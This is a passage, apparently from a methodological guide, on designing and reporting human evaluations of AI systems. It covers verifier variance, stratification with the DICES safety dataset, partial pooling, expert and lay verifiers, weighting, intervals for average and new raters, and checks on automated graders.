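With one verifier, the system × verifier variance stays at 0.1, so the coefficient can't exceed 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. A design with five verifiers needs the fewest verdicts here. The team would need more items if the pilot had found a larger system × item variance, and more verifiers if it had found a larger system × verifier variance.

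A pilot with three people would be a poor basis for this choice, however many questions they judged. Even with ten people comparing two systems, the true system × verifier variance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.3 times the estimate. At the upper end, five verifiers could not reach 0.90 with any number of questions, and ten would need 36 questions instead of 18. A cautious team would plan for a variance near the upper end.

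In a pilot, it makes sense to have many verifiers judge both systems' answers to the same few questions. If the team needs to distinguish verifiers who change their own verdicts from verifiers who consistently disagree with each other, some of them should judge a few answers again later. The team can also use the pilot to learn how long a verdict takes and where the instructions are unclear.

Ten experts judging ten questions for two systems would take 200 hours at an hour per verdict, more than the whole 120-hour study. When verdicts take this long, the team can treat the first part of the main study as the pilot and keep its verdicts, if the instructions don't change afterwards. It should choose the final numbers of experts and questions based on the variances, not on which system is ahead. A team that stops as soon as its preferred system has a significant lead will have a false positive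 rate far above its 5% threshold.

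## Comparing groups of verifiers

Adding verifiers makes an average steadier, but the average can still hide a difference between groups. Suppose ten benefits advisers and ten members of the public check the chatbot's answers, and the advisers pass 50% of them while the public pass 80%. The overall pass rate is 65%, which describes neither group. With 15 advisers and five members of the public, the overall rate would have been about 58%.

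To avoid this, a team can stratify its verifiers. It defines the groups, or strata, before it collects any verdicts, recruits a set number of people for each, and reports each group's result. It combines the results only if it can say which population the combined figure describes. The groups are chosen in advance because a team that already has the verdicts could keep splitting the verifiers by age, education or region until some difference appeared.

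Strata can differ in competence (expertise or access to sources), perspective (country, age or values) or working conditions (time limits, AI assistance or workload). A team can assign working conditions at random, so a large gap between verifiers with and without a time limit is probably an effect of the limit. Gaps between professions or age groups are harder to explain because a team can't assign people to them. For example, the advisers may also be older and better educated than the public, so the 30-point gap doesn't establish why the two groups judge differently.

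### Perspective: the DICES dataset

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to compare perspectives on chatbot safety. They used the 350 conversations and 123 raters that Pandita and colleagues later resampled. In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters, who all lived in the United States, judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 safety questions. A "yes" to any question meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe.

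Everyone judged the same conversations, so no group could look stricter just because it was given worse ones. That can happen when each rater sees only some of the items. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found an apparent link between being Hindu and how annotators rated comments full of slang and misspellings. They attribute it to coincidence, since more Hindu annotators happened to receive such comments and tended to rate them as not hateful.

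Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit equal numbers of raters for DICES in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. But nearly half of the raters came from the youngest band, and 16 were multiracial, a category outside the original plan. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104, an average of about seven for each combination of age band and race.

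The quality checks removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women and none of the 22 Latine raters, according to the published counts before and after the checks. More of the men may have been careless, or the checks may also have caught people who simply work fast. Either way, a quality check can change the comparison between groups, so a team should report how many people the check removed from each group.

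The remaining raters answered "safe" just over 60% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" 6%. The group with the highest agreement varied by measure. Latine raters had the highest reliability coefficient, but White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation on which Black and White raters differed sharply. A person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White raters.

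They also modelled a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. Race and gender mattered most in combination, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every racial group responded to how harmful a conversation was, especially Indigenous and South Asian raters.

### Chance differences and partial pooling

Small groups can differ by chance. The 34-point gap on the lynching conversation has a 95% interval of about 7 to 60 points, and the researchers picked that conversation as an example. If race made no difference to anyone's verdicts, testing at a 5% threshold would still produce a significant gap between Black and White raters on roughly 17 of 350 conversations. The history of lynching gives a good reason to expect a real difference here, but many comparisons have no such support. Comparing 12 groups in pairs takes 66 tests, and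 about three would be significant by chance.

The problem gets worse as the groups get smaller. Homan and colleagues report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them, so splitting them by education leaves at most five in the smaller group.

Partial pooling reduces the risk of over-reading such groups. It estimates each group's result as a mixture of the group's own average and the overall average:

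estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

The weight w is V(group) / [V(group) + V(sampling)], where V(group) measures how much groups truly differ and V(sampling) measures how much the average of a group that size would vary by chance. V(sampling) is larger for smaller groups, so the smaller a group is, the more its estimate moves from its own average towards everyone else's.

For the lynching conversation, the overall share of "unsafe" verdicts was 59%. Suppose groups' true shares typically lie about 10 percentage points from the overall share, which makes V(group) 0.1², or 0.01. The sampling variance is 0.59 × 0.41 divided by the number of people in the group. The last row of the table adds an imaginary group of five, four of whom said "unsafe".

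| Group | Raters | Said "unsafe" | w | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 36% | 0.51 | 47% |
| Black | 23 | 70% | 0.49 | 64% |
| Imaginary group | 5 | 80% | 0.17 | 62% |

The gap between Black and White raters halves to 17 points. The imaginary group had the highest raw share but no longer has the highest estimate, because it has so few verdicts that changing one would have moved its share by 20 points. The multilevel models that Homan and colleagues used do this kind of pooling for many groups at once and estimate V(group) from the data. The estimates here depend heavily on the value assumed for V(group). If groups typically lay 20 points from the overall share, the estimate for White raters would be 40% instead of 47%.

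Partial pooling moves a small group's estimate towards the majority's, which understates any real difference between them. A team that particularly cares about such a group should recruit more of its members and print the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

### How much demographic groups explain

Later work suggests that demographic groups explain rather little of the variation in verdicts. Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful comments, using separate terms for each annotator and each comment. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of one of these two had found demographic differences, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier analysis had no term for each annotator. Annotators in that dataset gave about 50 verdicts each, and without the term, 50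 verdicts from one strict older man can look like evidence about 50 older men.

Their method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have hidden some real differences. Combinations of characteristics did sometimes have clear effects. In the hate-speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Comparing age groups alone would have missed this because the two patterns partly cancel out.

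Such findings don't always recur, even in large samples. Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 annotators of another dataset into two halves that had similar characteristics and had judged the same comments. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. Some of the others may have narrowly missed the cut-off in one half, but a team with only 20 people per group should still be cautious about subgroup effects.

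Differences between items often matter far more than differences between groups of verifiers. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in whether annotators called a tweet sexist, and demographics and residual error made up the other 8%. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports weak links between annotators' backgrounds and how they labelled posts about US elections. The Cramér's V between political ideology and hate speech labels was 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. For a yes-or-no label, squaring V gives the share of variation explained, here about 3%.

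Group membership can change a result even when it explains only 3% of the variation. If two equally large groups together pass half of a chatbot's answers, 3% means that one group passes about 59% and the other 41%. A company that tested its chatbot only on the first group would greatly overestimate how many answers the second group would pass.

A group average is a poor guide to an individual's verdict. By the same figures, guessing each person's verdict from their group would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Stratification helps to estimate how a group will respond, but a team shouldn't treat one older verifier's verdict as representative of older people. Stratification may also be unnecessary for questions with little social content. *Beyond Consensus* reports that demographic attributes don't consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging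 whether two words have similar meanings.

### Competence: what the verifier knows

Another problem with comparing groups that differ in competence is that a way of checking AI systems may work only for people who already know some of the answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people without specialist knowledge could check an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Each question had two possible answers and covered law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language.

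In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's initial answer every time would have given 75%. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the discussion. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions where the model's initial answer was wrong.

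In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time and answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%, about the same as the model alone. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

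Ten further people did the research without AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points without AI help and 4 to 6 with it. Chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 6 points on 48 questions, so the assisted scores are little evidence of lasting differences in skill. The model's answers may have made good and bad verifiers score similarly. This still needs testing, because the unassisted group had only ten people and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random.

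Professional experience in medicine or law made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. Few participants had such experience, and the analysis measured its effect across all the questions together. A nurse might well do better on questions about surgery but not on those about contract law, and combining the two would make any benefit harder to detect.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. A replication showed a larger gap. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they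 knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

A person who answers the questions they know and defers to a model on the rest can be more accurate than the model alone, without checking its reasoning. Suppose the model answers 70% of questions correctly, the person knows the answers to 20%, and the two are independent. Together they are right on 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76% of questions. If a later model correctly answers every question that the person can, the pair does no better than that model alone.

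The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The link between messages and accuracy was also absent on a reading-comprehension task, where people working with the model had done well too. Still, a good result from knowledgeable verifiers may not hold for people who know less, or for the same people when they check a better system. A team can look for this by recording verifiers' own answers before showing them the AI system's output, then reporting results separately for people who did and didn't already know the answer.

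### Experts and lay verifiers on the same outputs

DICES allows a direct comparison between experts and the crowd, because a safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations and five others verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and on only 4% was the reverse true.

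A split this lopsided suggests that the groups differed in standards or knowledge, rather than making random slips. The experts worked for the company and wrote the guidelines that its raters follow, so they may have noticed policy violations that lay raters missed, or they may have been stricter about the same content. The majority label also doesn't show how many of the crowd agreed with the experts.

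Experts also need access to the right evidence. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use an AI agent to analyse their own images of tissue. All ten inspected images to check the agent's work and used their knowledge of the tissue to interpret them. Four opened the data in a separate image viewer, often because the agent had supplied only fixed plots. An expert who had only those plots might have judged little better than a non-expert, so a study comparing the two groups should state which sources each could consult.

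### Working conditions and verification time

AI assistance is a working condition that can help some verifiers and harm others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Without AI assistance, individual raters matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an automated rater. But on the 280 sentences where the automated rater was least confident, the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the automated rater.

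On those sentences, search results and quoted evidence improved people's accuracy, whereas showing the automated rater's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Jain and colleagues kept testing as the raters improved with practice. The evidence then stopped helping, and the assistance that also showed the AI's conclusions made the raters less accurate. A team that compares assisted and unassisted verifiers only in their first session could therefore choose a tool that later makes their work worse.

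Verification time is worth reporting as a result in its own right, since it limits how much checking an organisation can do. Mozannar and colleagues, cited by Hugie and colleagues, found that 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their session time considering and verifying an AI assistant's suggestions.

Verdict times are usually skewed, because a verdict can't take less than zero minutes but can occasionally take an hour. If five verdicts take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 38 minutes, the mean is 10 minutes and the median is 3. The median better describes a typical verdict, but a budget should use the mean, because multiplying it by the number of verdicts gives the total time. A team should report the median for each stratum, along with percentiles such as the 25th, 75th and 90th, to show how often verdicts take much longer.

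It also helps to separate time spent judging from time spent obtaining evidence. For example, one of the biologists got a working view of the data 24 minutes after the first attempt failed. Instructions also affect how long verifiers take. Recchia and colleagues suggested 20 minutes of research per question, and few participants took longer, even when the instructions explicitly allowed it.

Speed means little without accuracy, and overall accuracy can hide what matters. In this invented example, 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong:

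| | Median time | 90th percentile | Wrong answers caught | Right answers passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | 6 minutes | 25 minutes | 80% | 95% | 93.5% |
| Public | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 30% | 97% | 90.3% |

Members of the public take a third of the time and look almost as accurate, but they miss 70% of the wrong answers. Their accuracy still looks high because 90% of the answers are correct, so a verifier who accepted every answer without reading it would be 90% accurate.

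### Weighting by population and by competence

Population weighting multiplies each group's result by that group's share of a population and adds the products. Suppose 20 younger verifiers pass 80% of the chatbot's answers and 20 older verifiers pass 50%. If a quarter of the country's adults are in the older group, the weighted pass rate for all adults is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50%, or 72.5%. If the chatbot explains a pension scheme and 90% of its users are in the older group, the rate for its users is 53%. Both rates come from the same verdicts, so readers can't interpret a weighted rate unless the team names the population.

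Weighting makes the result less precise when it relies heavily on one group. The team paid 40 verifiers, but the pension figure is about as precise as an average from 24. Giving more weight to older verifiers recruited online also still leaves out older people who never use the internet.

Competence weighting gives more influence to verifiers who are more likely to be right, as Dawid and Skene's method does. It helps to judge whether an output is correct, such as whether the chatbot has the eligibility rules right, because a mistake doesn't become correct when most citizens share it. Population weighting helps to estimate what a particular group of people would think of an output. It suits the question of whether the chatbot's tone is condescending, because the reaction that matters is that of the citizens who use it.

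For DICES, the expert label is the natural choice if the developer wants to know whether a reply breaks its policy. To estimate how many of the chatbot's users would consider the reply unsafe, the developer would naturally use the crowd's verdicts, weighted towards those users. Averaging the two would measure neither of these things.

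## Reporting a result together with its spread

The developer in the DICES example could choose between the expert label and the crowd's verdicts because the dataset contains both. Readers of most evaluations have much less information. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts. They gave a paper credit for any information on a topic, however little.

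| Information | Share of papers that include it |
|---|---|
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% |
| A figure for agreement | 46% |
| Where the annotators came from (recruitment platform) | 35% |
| How the team resolved disagreements | 31% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

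Even among papers that reported more than one annotator, only 51% gave a figure for agreement. Reporting agreement has probably become more common. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review in which 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on long summaries (27%) did so. The three samples cover different kinds of paper, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Only two of the 44 papers in the *LongEval* sample released their raw verdicts.

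Mei and colleagues also report their own agreement, which in their methods section is 81% on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. In a paragraph about their study that they offer as a template for others, the figures are 73% and 0.54, apparently for the same questions about the same five trial papers. The slip is minor, but a reader would need the separate verdicts to find out which figures are right.

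### The average verifier and a new one

Suppose five verifiers judge the same large set of chatbot answers and pass 62, 70, 74, 78 and 86% of them, an average of 74%. A reader who plans to hire one verifier and wants to predict that person's pass rate needs a much wider interval than a reader who wants to estimate the average across many such verifiers.

The standard deviation of the five rates is 8.9 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 8.9 / √5, or 4.0 points. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. With five verifiers it has to extend 2.78 standard errors, because five people give only a rough estimate of how much verifiers differ. The interval is therefore 74% ± 11 points, or 63% to 85%.

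A new verifier may be stricter or more lenient than average, and the average itself is uncertain. Together, these give a standard deviation of 8.9 × √(1 + 1/5), or 9.8. Multiplying that by 2.78 gives a margin of 27 percentage points on either side of the average, for an interval of 47 to 101%.

The calculation gives an impossible pass rate of 101% because it assumes that pass rates have no upper or lower limit. Log-odds have no such limits, so the team should convert each pass rate p to log(p / (1 − p)), calculate the intervals on that scale, and convert the endpoints back to pass rates. The five rates become log-odds of 0.49, 0.85, 1.05, 1.27 and 1.82, with an average of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

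| 95% interval for | Calculated on percentages | Calculated on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The average verifier | 63–85% | 62–85% |
| A new verifier | 47–101% | 40–93% |

The choice of scale hardly affects the interval for the average, but it affects the interval for a new verifier a lot. With 20 verifiers and the same spread, the log-odds intervals would narrow to 70–79% for the average and 51–90% for a new verifier. Hiring more verifiers could make the interval for the average as narrow as the team likes, but the interval for a new verifier would stay wide because it reflects real differences between verifiers.

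Both intervals assume that the log-odds follow a normal distribution and that other verifiers resemble these five. They also apply only to this set of answers, because all five verifiers judged the same answers.

### An evaluation that shows each rater

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports its raters' results unusually fully. An AI system and 17 practising audiologists held text consultations with a simulated patient. For each of 58 cases, raters compared the system's consultation with a human's, without knowing which was which. Four audiologists served as raters, two for each consultation, and none scored a consultation of their own. The main score has a maximum of 5.

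The system scored 1.35 points higher on average. Li and colleagues also give the difference according to each rater, and recalculate the overall difference with each rater left out in turn:

| Rater | Cases on which they scored both consultations | AI minus human | Overall difference without this rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 28 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| R2 | 30 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| R3 | 26 | 2.34 | 1.10 |
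| R4 | 31 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

All four raters preferred the system, but R3 saw a gap nearly four times as large as R2 did. These per-rater results are much more useful than the intraclass correlation of 0.57, which the paper also reports.

Reporting only the average for each language would also have hidden R3's effect on the gap between languages. The system's lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but R3 rated only Chinese consultations, and without R3 the Chinese lead falls to about 1.3. Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether R3 was simply a more extreme rater or, as a native speaker, noticed more.

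The published 95% interval for the overall difference, 1.15 to 1.54, allows only for the choice of cases. The four raters' results average 1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A rough interval that allows for the choice of raters is therefore about 0.3 to 2.5 for the average of many such raters and −1.1 to 3.9 for a single new rater.

The first interval still supports the claim that audiologists like these would, on average, prefer the system. The second is wide partly because there were only four raters. It doesn't mean that a new rater is likely to prefer the humans, since these four favoured the system in 107 of 115 direct comparisons. But the data aren't enough to predict precisely how large a lead another audiologist would see.

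### What leaving one rater out can't show

Li and colleagues decided in advance to call the result robust if the system stayed ahead no matter which rater they removed. This is a good test of whether the result depends on one person, but it is easy to overinterpret.

Removing one of four equally weighted raters moves the average by a third of that rater's distance from it. The individual results span 1.70 points, from 0.64 to 2.34, so the averages with one rater removed should span about a third of that, or 0.57. They actually span 0.50, from 1.10 to 1.60. A reader who saw only those averages could easily conclude that the raters nearly agreed about the size of the lead.

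A result can pass the test even when one rater disagrees with it. If three raters put the system 2 points ahead and the fourth puts it 1 point behind, its average lead is 2 points without the fourth rater and 1 point without any one of the others. With more raters, removing one changes the average less.

The test also can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. The raters scored consultations with a 21-item rubric that Li and colleagues had also used to improve the system during development. The human audiologists never saw the rubric. Some of the system's lead may therefore come from doing what scores well on the rubric, such as checking whether the patient has understood. That may well be good practice, but removing raters can't show whether the rubric weights it correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Using raters who judge without the rubric would be a better check.

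### Comparing an automated grader with people

Mei and colleagues found that researchers increasingly use human verdicts to check automated graders. A grader can't match every physician if physicians disagree, so the spread between physicians is a natural standard for judging the grader. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, agreement in HealthBench ranged from 55 to 75%, both between physicians and between the automated grader and physicians. The grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709.

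Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". For "met", the score is

F1 = 2 × (cases both call met) / [2 × (cases both call met) + (cases only one calls met)]

*ClinConsensus*, which also uses macro-F1, explains that this measure is less affected than raw agreement when one verdict is more common. In HealthBench, 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the verdicts, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44 because its F1 for "not met" would be zero.

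Two matching ranges are rather weak evidence that the grader is as good as a physician. The grader could score near the bottom of its range on emergency advice while physicians score near the top of theirs. A comparison for each topic, with intervals, would be more convincing.

The grader and the physicians should also be scored against the same kind of reference. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, had two physicians judge each case, and they agreed on 75.6% of criteria. The paper uses their macro-F1 against each other, 0.756, as its reference line for automated graders. But another physician's verdicts contain errors, and adjudicated labels should contain fewer. If two physicians each err independently on 14% of criteria, they agree on about 76%. A grader that matched the correct label on 76% of criteria would then seem to equal the physicians, although its error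 rate was 24% and theirs was 14%.

Comparing the physicians with the adjudicated labels would avoid that problem but inflate their scores, because the labels largely consist of their own verdicts. The first and second physicians in *JHealthBench-L* score 0.858 and 0.898 against those labels.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a better arrangement because it keeps each physician's own verdict out of the reference used to score that physician. Three senior physicians independently judged 159 AI responses, and the study scored each physician against the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided.

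### A reporting list

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, recommended better reporting standards after reviewing 165 papers, and Mei and colleagues list 20 things a paper can report. For a study that treats its verifiers as a sample, the report should cover at least the following:

- Recruitment: where the verifiers came from, what qualified them, how many the team removed and why, and whether any of them helped to build the system.
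- Instructions: the full wording, the rating scale, any training, and what verifiers could see, including AI suggestions.
- Assignment: how many items each verifier judged, which items they had in common, and whether the order was random.
- Results per verifier: each person's average or pass rate, with intervals for the average verifier and for a new one.
- Variance components: the estimates, and which components the design could not separate.
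- Item-level distributions: how many items split the verifiers, and how evenly.
- Aggregation: the rule for combining verdicts, who settled disagreements, and how many labels changed as a result.
- Disaggregated data: one row for each verdict, with codes for the verifier and the item, the date, and whether the verdict came before or after any discussion.

The item-level distribution matters because the same average can describe different systems. If five verifiers each pass 80% of 100 answers, they may all pass the same 80 and fail the same 20, or each answer may get four passes and one fail. The team has 20 answers to fix in the first case and a disagreement about every answer in the second.

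Details of the instructions and assignment help readers work out why verifiers differed. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, trace systematic inconsistency mainly to unclear guidelines, complex tasks, unsuitable evaluators, small samples and rating scales. They also recommend shuffling the order in which evaluators see different systems' outputs. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot to find out whether disagreements come from the task design or from people's judgement. A team that runs a pilot should report what it changed afterwards.

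In the Hindustan Times, Tallam also suggests that buyers ask when the team behind a system already in use last checked its reference labels against live traffic. A label that was right in March may be wrong after the scheme's deadline changes in June.

The main result for the five verifiers above can fit in two sentences: "Five benefits advisers each passed between 62% and 86% of the answers, and 74% on average. The 95% interval is 62 to 85% for the average of similar advisers and 40 to 93% for one new adviser."

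### Cost and privacy

Mei and colleagues accept that documentation takes time and that teams working on fast-changing models may reasonably put speed first, but they ask those teams to be open about the trade-off. Most of the list takes little effort, because a team that has run a study already knows who judged what. Having several people judge the same items takes more work, but a subset may be enough. For a test that the team will repeat next week, it could keep the separate verdicts and write little else, but it should report the full list when it makes a public claim or decides to release a system.

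Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Li and colleagues call their raters R1 to R4, but readers also learn that R3 was the only one who rated just Chinese consultations. Anyone who knows the four raters could probably identify R3 and then see that R3 gave the human audiologists an average of 2.43 out of 5. Some of those audiologists may be R3's colleagues.

Random codes don't fully protect verifiers from being identified. The public HealthBench data identify physicians only by code, but Borgohain and Mariathas could still guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged. The guesses were rough, but someone with more background knowledge might do better. The risk is greatest when a file combines codes with age, profession and region, because a group of ten advisers may include only one woman over 60 from a particular town.

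A team can reduce the risk by asking for consent before the study, using new codes for each dataset, and publishing broad age bands instead of exact ages. It can also keep personal details in a separate file for researchers who agree not to identify anyone. If even the verdicts are too sensitive to publish, it can still release the variance components and the item-level distribution.

Withholding individual verdicts also prevents others from measuring how much verifiers differ. Borgohain and Mariathas could measure this for physicians only because the HealthBench data include separate verdicts with a code for each physician. Li and colleagues offer derived tables on request but don't publish full transcripts. Three members of Li's team work for a company that develops hearing technology, so a check by outsiders would be particularly valuable.

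### Turning the spread into a decision

A manager can use an interval of 62 to 85% to decide whether to approve the chatbot if the team sets a rule before it sees the results. Suppose the chatbot needs a pass rate of at least 65%. The team could release it if the whole interval for the average lies above 65%, reject it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise collect more verdicts or ask the person responsible to decide.

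The average of 74% clears the threshold, but the lower end of the interval, 62%, does not. The team therefore shouldn't release the chatbot yet. With 20 verifiers and the same average and spread, the lower end would be 70%, and the team could release it.

If a different local reviewer will sign off the chatbot in each office, the interval for a new verifier is more relevant. On the log-odds scale, about one new verifier in five would pass fewer than 65% of the answers. The manager can then decide whether to accept that roughly a fifth of offices would reject the system or to agree on a common standard first.

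Similar rules can be used to decide whether to accept an automated grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepts its grader if the grader's macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the grader's 95% interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet in a small study because the interval is wider. If the physicians score 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, and the grader scores 0.76 with an interval of 0.70 to 0.82, the grader fails. With a quarter as many items and the same score, the interval would be about twice as wide, from 0.64 to 0.88, and the grader would pass. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a fixed minimum would remove this advantage.

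Requiring a minimum level of agreement between verifiers would be a poor substitute for these rules, because a team can reach it by making the rubric more rigid. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting their coders to agree, and they succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.
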